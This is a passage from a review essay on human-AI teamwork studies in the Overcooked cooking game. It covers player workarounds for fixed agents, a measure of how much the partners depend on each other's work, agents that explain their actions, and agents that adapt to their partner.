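The controllable agent's higher ratings could come from players having a choice, from their getting a partner that suits them, or from both. For example, a player who likes serving can tell the controllable agent to leave the serving alone, while an agent with fixed settings might compete for that job. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask all players for their preferred settings, then give some players exactly those settings while telling them that the computer had chosen the settings.

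The comparison at equal scores also relies on statistical adjustment, because McDonald and Gonzalez did not make the scores equal in the games themselves. The players' choice of settings affected how many soups they delivered, and adjusting for a result that the treatment influenced can distort the estimated effect. Still, the same people played under all three conditions, and their choices for the final round were consistent with their ratings.

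### What might separate preference from score

Control has the best experimental support of the possible explanations, because McDonald and Gonzalez varied it directly. Their finding does not explain the 2021 or 2023 results by itself, since nobody in those studies had a settings panel. But players can have some control without one, such as when an agent picks up the onions they pass to it or joins them in making a tomato soup. If the agent ignores both, the player has to adjust. People plausibly value this informal control too, but the experiment did not test that.

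Obstruction is the most obvious explanation for why people prefer some agents to others, and many comments and ratings support it. But the agents people found least obstructive, CECP and CoMeDi, also scored highest, so their popularity could come from either. A better test would take two versions of one agent that differ only in whether they step aside in corridors, then slow the one that does until both teams score the same. If people still preferred that version, obstruction would matter apart from its effect on the score.

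The evidence on unpredictability is mixed. Showing people the settings made the partner seem much more predictable but hardly more enjoyable, which counts against the idea that predictability is enough. However, the estimate is not precise enough to rule out a small benefit, up to about half a soup's worth of enjoyment. The settings also describe only which jobs an agent favours. A player who knows that the agent tends to fill pots still doesn't know whether it will turn left or right at the next corner, which may matter more in a narrow ring.

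Some players may dislike having too little to do. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, one player liked the self-play agent in Cramped Room because it waited for the player to fetch a plate and deliver the soup, while the other agents rushed to do it themselves. Another thought CoMeDi could have reached the same score alone. Yu and colleagues slowed their agents partly because faster ones left people with little to contribute. This evidence is only suggestive, since none of the five studies in the table varied how much work was left to the player while keeping the score the same.

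The order in which people play with the agents could also make their preferences differ from the scores. Players are still learning the controls with the first agent, and they remember the last one best when ranking them. All five studies randomised or counterbalanced the order, so no agent had a built-in advantage. Order is therefore unlikely to explain large differences such as PIP's lead, but it could more easily explain small ones. With 66 people and three agents, one agent can easily be played last a few times more often than another, and moving one vote was enough to remove the reversal between GAMMA and GOAT.

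## The same agent, episode after episode (2024 to 2026)

Most of the studies described so far gave a player only a few minutes with each agent, often spread over several kitchens. With more time, a player can learn an agent's routine and fit in with it, but may give up a better plan to do so. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) showed this in Coordination Ring with an agent that Carroll and colleagues had put online.

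In one episode, the person put onions on the central counter for the agent to pick up, so that neither cook would have to walk round the ring. Once the first onion was on the counter, the agent stood still for about 80 per cent of the remaining time before it put an onion in a pot, and the team scored 0.

In another episode, the person copied the agent's routine, which the researchers had worked out by playing with it repeatedly. Both cooks walked clockwise, fetching onions and carrying them to the pots. The team scored 40, or two soups at the usual 20 points each.

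Walking clockwise worked because the person gave up on passing onions. Passing saves walking and would probably have been the better plan with a partner that picked the onions up, but it was worthless with this agent, so a player who wants points should stop trying it. The score then rises from 0 to 40, which looks like a team learning to cooperate, although only the person adjusted.

The demonstration consists of only two episodes, chosen to illustrate a point, and the researchers did not measure how many soups a pair could make in this kitchen by passing if the partner joined in. The agent had trained with a model that imitates people, and Paleja and colleagues suggest that the recordings used to build that model may not have included this way of playing. Training with a human-like partner evidently does not prepare an agent for every sensible thing a person might try.

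### What the better plan is worth

Paleja and colleagues measured the loss in a kitchen they designed, called Optional Collaboration. Each cook can work alone, or the two can pass ingredients across a central counter and make soups that mix onions and tomatoes. A mixed soup earns 50 points and a soup with one ingredient earns 30.

The researchers wrote two simple scripts and let each control both cooks. The team scored 408 when the cooks shared ingredients, a third more than the 306 it scored when they worked separately, even though passing took extra time.

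Neither total is a multiple of ten, so the scores evidently include the small rewards the paper lists for intermediate steps, such as 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot. If each soup took three ingredients, both totals would be consistent with six finished soups and a little unfinished work. The gain from sharing would then come from higher-value soups rather than a larger number of soups.

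A Fictitious Co-Play agent trained for this kitchen averaged 295 points with an artificial partner, close to the score of the script for separate work. Paleja and colleagues suspect the untrained cooks in its training pool are the reason. These cooks, about a third of its practice partners, acted at random, so the agent had to learn to do the whole job itself and had less reason to rely on a partner's help.

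The researchers did not test this explanation by training an agent without those partners. It is plausible, but removing the weak partners may not solve the problem. When Strouse and colleagues left out both the untrained and the half-trained partners in 2021, their agent delivered less than half as many soups with the human proxy.

### Four episodes in each kitchen

For the user study, Paleja and colleagues recruited 50 people and assigned ten to each of five conditions. Everyone played four episodes of 200 timesteps in Forced Coordination and four in Optional Collaboration. The researchers told them to aim for their best score in the fourth.

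In four of the conditions, the agent started with a small decision tree. The tree checked yes-or-no facts about the kitchen, such as what each cook was holding, and then picked a subtask with a certain probability. After the researchers removed branches that could never apply, the tree for Forced Coordination had only two end points and the one for Optional Collaboration had three. The fifth condition used a Fictitious Co-Play agent, whose neural network is too complicated for a player to read.

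| Condition | Between episodes | Gain in Forced Coordination | Gain in Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player edits the tree | The player changes the agent's rules on screen | Not significant | Significant |
| Agent retrains | The agent trains for five minutes using the player's recent games, and the player sees its tree | Not significant | Significant |
| Visible tree | The player sees the unchanged tree | Not significant | Not significant |
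| Hidden tree | The player takes a short break | Not significant | Not significant |
| Fictitious Co-Play | The player takes a short break | Not significant | Not significant |

*Change in score from the first to the fourth episode in the study by Paleja and colleagues.*

Scores rose significantly only in Optional Collaboration, and only when the agent could change. Some of that gain presumably came from the agent improving rather than from people learning to play with it. The three conditions with a frozen agent are better evidence about workarounds, and none of them produced a significant gain.

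This is weak evidence that people failed to adapt, because a group could easily learn something and still miss the threshold for significance. Paleja and colleagues tested five conditions, so they required a p-value below 0.01 in each. They used a signed-rank test, which ranks people's changes in score by size and compares the rises with the falls. With ten people, the result reaches that threshold only if almost everyone improves. If nine people improved and one got worse, it would still fall short unless that person's change was among the three smallest.

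The Fictitious Co-Play agent was a strong partner from the start. In Forced Coordination, people's best scores with it were significantly higher than in every other condition. In Optional Collaboration, they were also higher than in every other condition, but the difference from the editable tree was not significant.

Yet people playing with it did not score much above the 306 points of the script for separate work. The other script showed that another 100 points were possible, but only with a partner who joins in the passing. People may have found the best way to play with this agent within an episode or two. If so, four more episodes would not help much, but a new partner might.

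The visible-tree condition also helps test whether people fail to work around habits because they can't see them. Players in this condition could read every rule the agent followed, but showing the tree had no measurable benefit over hiding it.

One reason may be that the tree agents played poorly. In Optional Collaboration the tree averaged only 171 points in simulation, and knowing an agent's rules does not make up for bad rules. The layout matters too, since in Forced Coordination the player can't take over work that the agent neglects. The agents also chose whole subtasks, while a path planner handled movement and updated the route at every timestep. Players were therefore less likely to encounter rigid routes like those of the 2019 agents, which are the easiest kind of habit to work around once a player knows about them.

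Paleja and colleagues think that four episodes may have been too few. When players edited the tree in Forced Coordination, average scores fell after the first episode and later rose again. The researchers compare this to Tuckman's model, in which a human team's performance often drops while its members sort out how to work together. In the third and fourth episodes, several of these players scored more than anyone had with Fictitious Co-Play. With ten people the dip could be chance, but a study can end just before players' adjustments improve their scores.

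The ratings mostly followed the scores. In Optional Collaboration, people rated the hidden-tree agent as less fluent to work with than the editable-tree agent or the Fictitious Co-Play agent. In Forced Coordination, the ratings did not differ between conditions.

### Twenty episodes in Cramped Room

The 20-episode study by McDonald and Gonzalez followed players for much longer and also included human pairs. The researchers recruited 29 people to play with the frozen self-play agent and 40 to play in pairs. After they excluded people who were inactive or left the web page, 23 people playing with the agent and 18 human pairs remained. Everyone kept the same partner throughout.

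The human pairs improved steadily, unlike the people with the agent, whose scores stayed flat while their share of the deliveries grew.

McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people paired with the agent probably kept learning too, but that the agent "masked" their improvement. The agent could do most of the cooking alone, so the team's score did not depend much on the person. Two people have to work out a shared plan from scratch, so their score has more room to rise.

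Judging by the human pairs, people who played with the agent probably learned something. Both groups used the same controls and cooked the same soup, and 20 episodes of practice should help with those regardless of partner. But the comparison can't show how much of that learning the agent hid, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random. A human pair also contains two learners, so its score would rise faster even if each person learned at the same rate as the people with the agent.

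Another of their results suggests that the masking was incomplete. Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 soups per episode, substantially more than a person and the agent, so a better second cook would have raised the score. The agent could have hidden a small improvement, but the score should have risen noticeably if people had become as useful as a second copy of the agent.

The cap on pay may have reduced people's motivation to improve. Participants earned three cents per soup, up to $1.50, or 50 soups. A player whose team averaged five soups per episode would reach the cap after ten episodes and earn nothing more for the other ten. The human pairs had the same cap and improved anyway, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

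The change in deliveries is the most interesting part for workarounds. When the team's total stays the same, each extra soup the person delivers means one fewer delivered by the agent. If a team makes five soups in every episode and the person goes from delivering two to delivering three, the person's role has changed but the team is no better off.

McDonald and Gonzalez observe that people seemed more inclined to deliver soups than to put onions in the pot. Some may have enjoyed serving because that is when the team scores. Others may have become quick enough to reach the finished soup before the agent did. Delivering could also have been a workaround. The self-play agents of 2019 would use only one delivery route in this room, and a player who carries the soup does not have to keep that route clear for the agent. However, the paper does not report whether this agent had a similar habit.

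Delivery counts also leave out who filled the pot. A measure introduced in 2025 captures more by assessing how much the players depend on each other's work. McDonald and Gonzalez ran the study as a proof of concept and did not design it to separate these explanations.

### Reading a flat score

A flat score over many episodes can mean that the player learned nothing, that the player learned but the agent's skill masked it, or that the player found a workaround that redistributed the work without producing more soups. Movement logs or a change of partner can help tell these apart.

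If a player has learned nothing, their logged behavior should change as little as their score. The player would get into as many stand-offs in the last episode as in the first, take as long to fetch an onion and do the same share of each subtask. In McDonald and Gonzalez's data, the share of deliveries changed, so people must have changed how they played in some way. Paleja and colleagues report only scores and ratings for their frozen agents, so we can't tell whether people changed how they played with them.

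If the agent is masking what the player has learned, the player should waste fewer moves and finish each subtask sooner, while one or both cooks spend more time waiting for the pot. This is plausible in Cramped Room because it has only one pot. Under the standard rules a soup cooks for 20 timesteps, so no team can make more than 20 soups in 400 timesteps, and the real limit is lower because someone also has to fill and empty the pot. As a team approaches that limit, an improving player can add fewer extra soups.

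Researchers could run a simple test without recruiting anyone by pairing the agent with a cook who stands out of the way and does nothing. If the agent delivered almost as many soups alone as it did with a person, the score would be a poor measure of what that person had learned. Researchers could then give experienced players a weaker partner, who leaves more of the work to them, and compare them with newcomers.

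If a player is working around an agent's habit, the player's logged moves should change in ways that match the habit. For example, a player in Coordination Ring might lose 60 timesteps to stand-offs in the first episode, and by the tenth avoid every stand-off by taking a longer route that adds 60 timesteps. The score would be the same in both episodes, but the log would contain fewer blocked moves and more walking. The player may well prefer the tenth episode, because a detour is less annoying than pushing against an agent that won't move.

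To check that the change is specific to the agent, researchers could replace that agent with an equally good one that has the opposite habit. General skills, such as knowing the keys, would carry over, but a habit of walking clockwise would not and could make things worse at first. The score should drop after the switch and then recover as the player learns the new routine. If it doesn't drop, the player has probably learned something more general, such as how to watch any partner and keep out of its way.

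These explanations can all be true at the same time, even of one player. Also, if half the players find a good workaround and the other half get tired or bored, the average curve may be flat even though few players' own curves are. Plotting each player separately would show this.

In *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people played rounds of five episodes with each of two agents. The delivery rate stayed flat with one agent and rose with the other. Both agents were designed to adjust to their partner, so the rise may have come from the agent rather than the player.

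Players' reports of whether they or the agent changed are not reliable. In the user study for *CooT*, 36 people played eight episodes in a row with each of four agents, three of which did not learn between episodes. By the researchers' count, 12 of the 108 comments on those three agents described them as adapting. One player wrote that over time the agent "learns to back off when I want to move". Others thought these agents had got worse.

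Some of these impressions may come from chance or from an agent reacting to events within an episode. But a player who has learned when to enter a corridor will also be blocked there less often, and could easily credit the agent. A high rating for the agent's adaptiveness after several episodes may therefore mean that the player has found a workaround.

### Agents that announce what they are doing

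In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested whether players might find workarounds sooner if the agent told them what it was trying to do. Thirty-eight people, most of them experienced gamers, each played four 80-second episodes in Counter Circuit with the same frozen agent. Fourteen received no messages, 14 saw written messages at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard them spoken by a computer voice.

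One part of the agent, the manager, chose one of 12 subtasks, such as picking up an onion from a counter, and another part chose the moves to carry it out. A program turned the manager's choice into a sentence when the person stood on or near the agent's path, or when the agent began a step essential for the next soup, had walked a long way since the last message, or switched to a new subtask. If the person was in the way, the message might begin "Excuse me, I want to", followed by the subtask. The program left at least six seconds between messages because people in early trials could not keep up with a constant stream.

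The messages did not raise scores. People without them averaged 125 points and people with them averaged 114, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.136). Scores rose by 9.3 points per episode with messages and 4.6 without, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.087). Scores rose fastest with speech, at 11.2 points per episode.

Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt faster, but the people who received messages may only have been catching up after a worse start. If the reported scores are averages over all four episodes, straight lines with these slopes would run from about 118 to 132 points without messages and from about 100 to 128 with them. People with messages would then have started almost one soup behind and nearly caught up by the end. The messages may have distracted them at first, or the groups may have differed by chance. With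 so few people, the study could reliably detect only large effects.

Across the three groups combined, scores rose by about 23 points over the four episodes, a little more than one soup. Scores can therefore improve with a frozen agent, even in a short study. Players may have more to learn in Counter Circuit than in Cramped Room, since they can learn to pass onions across the middle counter. But every participant played with the same agent, so the rise could come from general practice as easily as from learning the agent's habits.

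The clearest effect was on how people felt about the agent. People rated their bond with it as a working partner on a seven-point scale, and the average was 3.2 with spoken messages, 4.3 with written messages and 4.7 with none. This difference remained significant after correcting for the 13 scales tested. Ratings of mental demand and effort hardly differed between spoken and written messages, so the extra work of listening does not seem to explain the lower bond ratings.

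Fernandes and Sardinha think that the spoken messages raised expectations that the agent could not meet. The manager chooses again at every timestep, so the agent may announce one subtask and switch to another a moment later. A player with written messages noticed this and started watching the agent's actions instead of reading its messages. Written messages are easier to ignore than speech, and another player did not notice them until the last episode. The explanation is reasonable, but only ten people heard the speech, and the quality of the computer voice depended on their browser. An unpleasant voice could also have lowered the ratings.

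The messages may also have contained the wrong information for finding a workaround. They told the player the agent's current choice, such as wanting to fetch an onion, but to plan ahead the player needs to know what it usually does, such as which way it walks round the loop or where it waits while the soup cooks. The visible tree in the study by Paleja and colleagues described the agent's general rules and did not raise scores either, although that agent had other weaknesses. So far, neither kind of information has clearly helped people score more with a frozen agent.

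Fernandes and Sardinha do not report how often the players got in each other's way, so it is unknown whether the messages reduced blocking. One person who heard the spoken messages scored 120 points in all four episodes and felt that the agent blocked them more each time. The agent may have blocked them more, or the repeated "Excuse me" may have drawn attention to encounters that the player would otherwise have forgotten. The program already had to detect when a person was near the agent's path to trigger those messages. Running the same check silently for the group without messages, and counting the detections in each episode, would show whether people learned to keep clear.

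## Scores that hide who did the work (2025 to 2026)

When an agent is capable, the team's score can hide what a person has learned. This may have happened in McDonald and Gonzalez's 20-episode study, where the score stayed flat while people's share of the deliveries grew. The score can also hide what an agent fails to do if its human partner is capable. Biswas and colleagues raised this second problem in *Who is Helping Whom?*, which came out in 2025 and appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2026.

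If an agent in Counter Circuit stands in a corner, out of the way, the person can still fetch the onions, fill the pots and serve the soup, and both players earn the points. Anyone who sees only the score may conclude that the agent cooperates well. An idle agent can't earn points in Forced Coordination, where neither player can serve a soup alone.

Biswas and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, constructive interdependence, which counts how often one player's useful work depends on something the other player did.

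### Following one onion across the counter

The measure describes each action by the facts that must be true before a player can take it (its preconditions) and the facts it makes true (its added effects). This way of describing actions comes from STRIPS, a planning system from 1971. Two actions by different players are interdependent if

add(a_j, at time t₀) ⊆ pre(a_i, at time t₀ + k).

Here player j, the giver, acts first and makes certain facts true. Player i, the receiver, acts k timesteps later and needs those facts. For an onion that a person passes to an agent in Counter Circuit, the count works like this:

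1. The person puts the onion on the middle counter, which makes "onion on counter" true.
2. The agent picks it up from the other side. It could not have done so unless "onion on counter" was true, so the two actions form an interdependent pair.
3. The agent puts the onion in a pot, and the finished soup reaches the serving point. The pair has now contributed to the team's goal.
4. The program checks that the onion did not go back to the person as a loose onion, and that the agent had not already held it as one. This excludes onions that the players merely pass back and forth.

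The pair then counts as one of the episode's constructive interdependencies. If time runs out while the onion is still in the pot, or if the agent puts it back on the counter and the person takes it, the pair is non-constructive. The person can still carry the finished soup without making the pair non-constructive, because by then the onion is no longer in the state it was in when it was handed over.

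### Two episodes worth 100 points

The two episodes below are invented. Both take place in Counter Circuit, and both teams serve five soups, which need 15 onions.

| | The person does everything | The players pass onions |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Fetches 15 onions, fills the pots, serves five soups | Fetches 15 onions and puts them on the middle counter |
| Agent | Stands in a corner | Picks up the 15 onions, fills the pots, serves five soups |
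| Score | 100 | 100 |
| Constructive interdependencies | 0 | At least 15 |

*An invented illustration of equal scores with different amounts of cooperation.*

The second count is "at least" 15 because any dishes the players pass to each other would add to it.

Two of the real agents showed nearly this contrast when each played with a copy of itself in Counter Circuit. Both pairs averaged 120 points, or six soups, but one averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies and the other 1.8.

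### Offering onions to four agents

The first of those two agents was COLE (Cooperative Open-ended Learning), which focuses its training on partners it does not yet work well with. The second was HSP. Biswas and colleagues also tested MEP and a Fictitious Co-Play agent.

One test used a scripted cook that followed the plan Carroll and colleagues had described for Counter Circuit. The cook put onions on the middle counter and left the agent to collect them, fill the pots and serve. Across 50 runs, MEP teams averaged 43 points and COLE teams 36. HSP and Fictitious Co-Play teams scored nothing.

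Even the teams that scored hardly cooperated. MEP's 43 points equal about 6.5 onions' worth of soup, but the results table lists only 0.83 constructive interdependencies. (The paper's text gives 1.83, so one figure is wrong.) Since the scripted cook only passed onions, MEP must have fetched most of its onions itself, even though there was a supply on the counter.

HSP's zero is surprising because in 2023 it passed onions with people in this kitchen better than its rivals did. The scripted cook may be a harder partner than a person in one respect, since it keeps passing onions even if nobody takes them. A person who sees them pile up can stop and carry them instead. The agents may also have been unfamiliar with crowded counters, although the paper does not test this.

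Biswas and colleagues attribute the failures to how the agents learned. Passing an onion only helps if the other cook picks it up. Early in training, neither cook has learned to do its part, so putting onions on the counter wastes time while carrying them to the pot earns points. Training reinforces carrying, and the agents rarely try passing again. Researchers call this a shadowed equilibrium, because the poor results of half-learned cooperation hide the better plan. The explanation fits Counter Circuit well, though COLE's frequent handovers when paired with a copy of itself show that training does not always end this way.

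### Thirty-one people in two kitchens

For the user study, Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 people at their university, five for a pilot and 31 for the final study. Almost two thirds of the 36 were unfamiliar with Overcooked. After a practice round with a scripted agent, each participant played 16 rounds, each with a different trained partner, in Counter Circuit or Forced Coordination.

The paper describes the task inconsistently. The main text sets a target of three soups, but the appendix describes serving one soup within 60 seconds. The best teams scored 120 points, so at least some rounds went well past both targets.

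| Agent | Counter Circuit: points | Counter Circuit: count | Counter Circuit: count per soup | Forced Coordination: points | Forced Coordination: count | Forced Coordination: count per soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 0.5 | 56.9 | 11.37 | 4.0 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 44.1 | 8.69 | 3.9 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 0.7 | 60.6 | 12.05 | 4.0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22.6 | 0.97 | 0.9 | 35.3 | 7.06 | 4.0 |

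*Average points and constructive interdependencies with human partners, from the study by Biswas and colleagues. The counts per soup are calculated from the averages.*

In Counter Circuit, no team averaged even one constructive interdependence per soup, while the full passing plan would produce at least three. Team score was only weakly correlated with the number of these interdependencies (r = 0.19). COLE teams scored more than three times as much as Fictitious Co-Play teams but cooperated less per soup served.

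In Forced Coordination the correlation was much stronger (r = 0.81, p < 0.001). Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reliable sign of cooperation when neither player can manage alone. This is true because the layout guarantees it. Every soup needs three onions and a dish from the other side of the counter, so each delivery requires four handovers, and the averages are almost exactly four. Counting handovers therefore adds little information beyond the score in this kitchen, and it is odd that the correlation was not closer to 1.

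### How often people offered and agents accepted

Biswas and colleagues also counted triggers, which are actions that the other player could build on, such as putting an onion on the counter. They then measured how many triggers the agent did not respond to.

| Agent | Scripted cook, Counter Circuit | People, Counter Circuit | People, Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 89% | 70% | 38% |
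| MEP | 76% | 82% | 40% |
| HSP | 100% | 81% | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 100% | 98% | 37% |

*Share of the partner's triggers that the agent did not take up, from the study by Biswas and colleagues.*

The program can't distinguish an onion offered to the agent from one a person put down just to free their hands for a dish, so some unused triggers aren't ignored offers of cooperation. In Forced Coordination, where an agent beside the pots can't cook without the person's onions, the agents still left about two fifths of the triggers unused. Some of these were probably spare onions or onions that arrived too late in the round. But the rates of unused triggers in Counter Circuit are 32 to 62 percentage points higher, which is hard to explain by spare onions alone.

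It is less clear how often people made offers. According to the paper, triggers made up 52 to 67 per cent of people's subtasks in Counter Circuit and 43 to 45 per cent in Forced Coordination. But a cook has to pick up an onion before putting it down, so if only items placed on counters were triggers, they could not make up much more than half of all subtasks. Either the percentages leave out some subtasks, or triggers also include other actions, such as filling a pot. In its main text, the paper interprets the figures as a sign that people often tried to cooperate, but in its appendix it interprets them as a sign that some people did not want to. People evidently gave the agents many chances to cooperate, but it is unknown how many they intended as offers.

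In the Fictitious Co-Play teams, the person did nearly all the adapting. The agent took up fewer than 2 per cent of people's triggers, yet these teams still averaged about one constructive interdependence per round. Nearly all of these must have come from the person using something the agent had set up.

### What an ignored offer looks like

A player who bumps into an agent knows at once that something is wrong, but an ignored onion is harder to interpret. The player puts an onion on the counter and goes to fetch another, while the agent walks past carrying its own or waits by a pot. Nothing on the screen shows that the agent will never take the onion, and for the first few seconds the agent might just be busy.

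Each counter tile holds one item, so if the player keeps passing, the middle counter fills up. By the time the player goes back to carrying onions round the loop, they have spent time on a plan that produced no soup.

An earlier version of the paper found signs of this in games between COLE and simulated partners. The partners put onions on the counter more often than COLE picked them up. Most of the items the partners took from the counters appeared to be ones they had put there themselves, so they were often taking back what they had offered.

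The published results don't show whether people stopped offering onions to an agent that never took them, because Biswas and colleagues do not report how the number of triggers changed within a round or between rounds. The partner also changed every round, so a player had little chance to give up on a particular agent and stick to that decision.

The averages don't show people giving up within a round. Triggers made up 58 per cent of people's subtasks with the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which ignored nearly all of them, and 60 per cent with COLE, which ignored 70 per cent. This is weak evidence that people kept trying, because an average could hide a player who offered many onions in the first half of a round and none in the second. A better test would have people play repeatedly with one agent that takes onions and one that doesn't. If people learn to stop, their offers should decline only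 with the agent that doesn't take them.

### Players thought the agents responded

After each round, participants rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In Counter Circuit, "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" averaged 3.33 and "My partner attempted to work with me" averaged 3.31, both significantly above the neutral score of 3 (p = 0.003 and p = 0.006). The 24 people in the comparison between kitchens rated their partner's responsiveness higher in Forced Coordination (p = 0.035).

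People therefore tended to agree slightly that their partners responded to them, in a kitchen where the agents left most of the players' triggers unused. Biswas and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on opinions alone. But the players may have been judging responses that the count leaves out because they don't involve taking an onion, such as stepping aside in a corridor or going to the pot the player isn't using. Some players may also have made no deliberate offers, and so had no ignored offers to complain about.

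The significance tests for Counter Circuit also overstate the evidence because they treat 169 ratings as independent, although the ratings come from at most 31 people. The paper does not break the ratings down by agent, so high ratings for a responsive agent could hide low ratings for an unresponsive one. Biswas and colleagues wanted to know whether rounds with high counts also felt more cooperative. They could have tested this by comparing each round's rating with its count, but they report only average ratings, which can't answer the question.

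### When a low count is the better choice

Low interdependence is not necessarily a fault. Passing an onion means putting it down and picking it up an extra time, which is worthwhile only if it saves enough walking. In Cramped Room, the onions are so close to the pot that passing them would usually waste time. Even in Counter Circuit, COLE made many handovers with its own copy but scored no more points than HSP, which made few.

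In tests with simulated partners, too, higher scores did not always come with more cooperation. In Counter Circuit, HSP teams scored 160 points with an average of 4.5 constructive interdependencies, while COLE teams scored 100 with 7.5. The paper's example of a high score with little cooperation is MEP, which scored 140 with a count of 1.05. That count is doubtful, because MEP's counts for both kitchens are identical in the tables for simulated partners and for copies, which suggests a transcription error.

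Biswas and colleagues call these simulated partners learned models of human behaviour, which overstates how human they are. Wang and colleagues trained them with private rewards like those in hidden-utility self-play, not on recordings of people. The results are therefore better evidence of how the agents cope with partners that have particular preferences than of how they cope with people.

A count of zero also does not show who did the work. In the first invented episode above, the person did everything. But two cooks who each run one pot, fetch their own onions and serve their own soups would also score zero, even if they split the work evenly and never got in each other's way. To tell these cases apart, researchers would also need each player's share of the subtasks.

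The count of constructive interdependencies leaves out most of the workarounds people use, because each one has to involve an object that ends up in a served soup. If a player backs out of a corridor to let the agent through with a soup, the delivery depends on that step back, but the step isn't counted. Walking round the loop to avoid a stand-off isn't counted either. A player could therefore spend a whole episode adjusting to the agent and get the same count as someone who ignored it.

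Taking over neglected work can even lower the count. If the agent leaves onions on the counter and the person carries them, the team may serve more soup with fewer handovers. The measure is most useful in a kitchen where passing is clearly worthwhile, and when read alongside the score, each player's share of the work and some record of who gave way.

### Rewarding the handovers

Biswas and colleagues also tried using the measure to train agents. They added constructive interdependence to the ordinary reward:

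r_modified = r_task + α × r_teaming,

with α, the weight of the second term, set to 0.3. They trained Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and HSP agents for five million timesteps with the new reward and with the old one. Interdependence rose steadily in training with the new reward and hardly changed with the old one, while the score remained about the same.

The requirement that an onion must not go back and forth prevents an agent from earning extra reward by passing the same onion repeatedly. The agent could still learn to hand over onions that would have been quicker to carry. The extra handovers did not raise the score, so their value would have to come from working better with people who want to pass. Biswas and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and did not test the retrained agents with people.

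In *NestRL*, Biswas and colleagues used a kitchen in which every recipe needs one ingredient from each player's side, so a person can't make up for an idle agent. People delivered the dish in 79.6 per cent of episodes with the new agent and in 52.0 per cent with an earlier one, PACE.

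## Partners that adjust to the player (2022 to 2026)

A workaround for a frozen agent keeps working from one episode to the next. If the agent also adjusts, a workaround learned in one episode may be unnecessary in the next or cause a new problem. In Coordination Ring, for example, two cooks who both change direction after a clash will meet head on again.

How often this happens depends on how readily each switches direction. Suppose that after every clash the agent switches with probability p and the person with probability q. The clashes end only when exactly one of them switches, which has probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) after any given clash.

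| | Person who usually switches (q = 0.9) | Person who rarely switches (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent (p = 0) | 1.1 | 10 |
| Agent that usually switches (p = 0.9) | 5.6 | 1.2 |

*Average number of clashes before both walk the same way, in an invented example.*

The adjusting agent helps a stubborn player a lot but gets in the way of one who gives way. Real players would probably notice this and stop giving way, so 5.6 is pessimistic.

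Few researchers have studied both sides adjusting at once. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works, found only seven in which people and AI adapt to each other. Only the people adapt in 12, only the AI adapts in eight, and neither adapts in the other 23.

How long a workaround lasts also depends on when the agent adjusts. An agent that adjusts only within an episode starts afresh each time, so a player can learn how it usually reacts. But if the agent carries information between episodes, a workaround can be out of date before the next game begins.

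### A first and a second meeting

Shih, Ermon and Sadigh (2022), in *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games*, built an agent that updates between episodes. One part of the agent describes the person's style as a short list of numbers, and the other describes the current state of the kitchen. Multiplying the two gives the agent's preference for each action. After a game, the agent changes only the style numbers, so that it better predicts what the person did.

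Fifty people played two 40-second games with each of five agents on the Counter Circuit layout. In the second game, teams with the new agent averaged 26 points, significantly more than teams with any other agent.

All five agents updated between games, so the study had no unchanging agent for comparison. A rise in score could also have come from people's extra practice by the second game. The researchers also tested the agents with cloned players, which do not learn. With these players, the new agent's average rose only from 21 to 24 points, with a margin of about 2 on each figure, so its own adjustment probably contributed little.

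### CooT and its record of earlier episodes

*CooT* describes an agent that keeps a record of its last five episodes with a partner and uses that record to choose every action. The agent does this without changing its parameters, much as a language model can follow examples in a prompt.

To train CooT, the researchers paired each of 36 artificial partners, many with private rewards, with a matching agent that had learned to play well with it. CooT received five recorded episodes of one such pair and a kitchen state from elsewhere in the data, and learned to predict what the matching agent would do in that state. Because the state did not follow from the recordings, CooT could not just continue them and had to infer what kind of partner they showed.

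The record starts empty with each new partner. The program adds each episode when it ends and keeps only the five most recent. CooT receives only the current state and a few earlier ones from the episode in progress, so nearly all of its adjustment happens between episodes.

Tests with artificial partners show what the agent can learn, because those partners never change. In Coordination Ring, CooT averaged 29.6 points in the first episode and 39.6 over the first five, which works out to about 42 for episodes two to five. It averaged about 43 in episodes six to ten, so nearly all of the gain came early. In Counter Circuit, CooT hardly improved, scoring 21.3 points in the first episode and averaging 22.7 over ten.

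When the researchers replaced the partner with one that had different preferences, CooT took one to six episodes to recover. A person who adopts a new workaround may therefore spend several episodes with an agent that is still responding to how they used to play.

In the eight-episode human study, 36 people played in Coordination Ring with CooT, MEP, HSP and BC. BC was a cloned agent that imitated the matching agents using only the current state.

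| Agent | Points | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | Chosen as best | Comments describing adaptation | Negative comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| MEP | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| BC | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 | 3 | 19 |
| HSP | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 | 5 | 21 |

*Results with human partners in the CooT study. Each agent received 36 comments.*

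Half the players chose CooT as the best agent, twice as many as expected from random choice. It is less clear that they chose it because it adapted, since they rated MEP almost as adaptive, although MEP remembers nothing between episodes. They also wrote slightly fewer negative comments about MEP than about CooT.

A language model sorted the 144 comments, and a researcher checked the results. Some players described CooT changing. One wrote that it blocked them at first but became better at working with them, and another wrote that it blocked them less over time. But several of the nine comments counted as adaptation describe good cooperation and mention no change, such as "The agent can wait me to put onions." One player thought CooT was best at the beginning and became confusing later.

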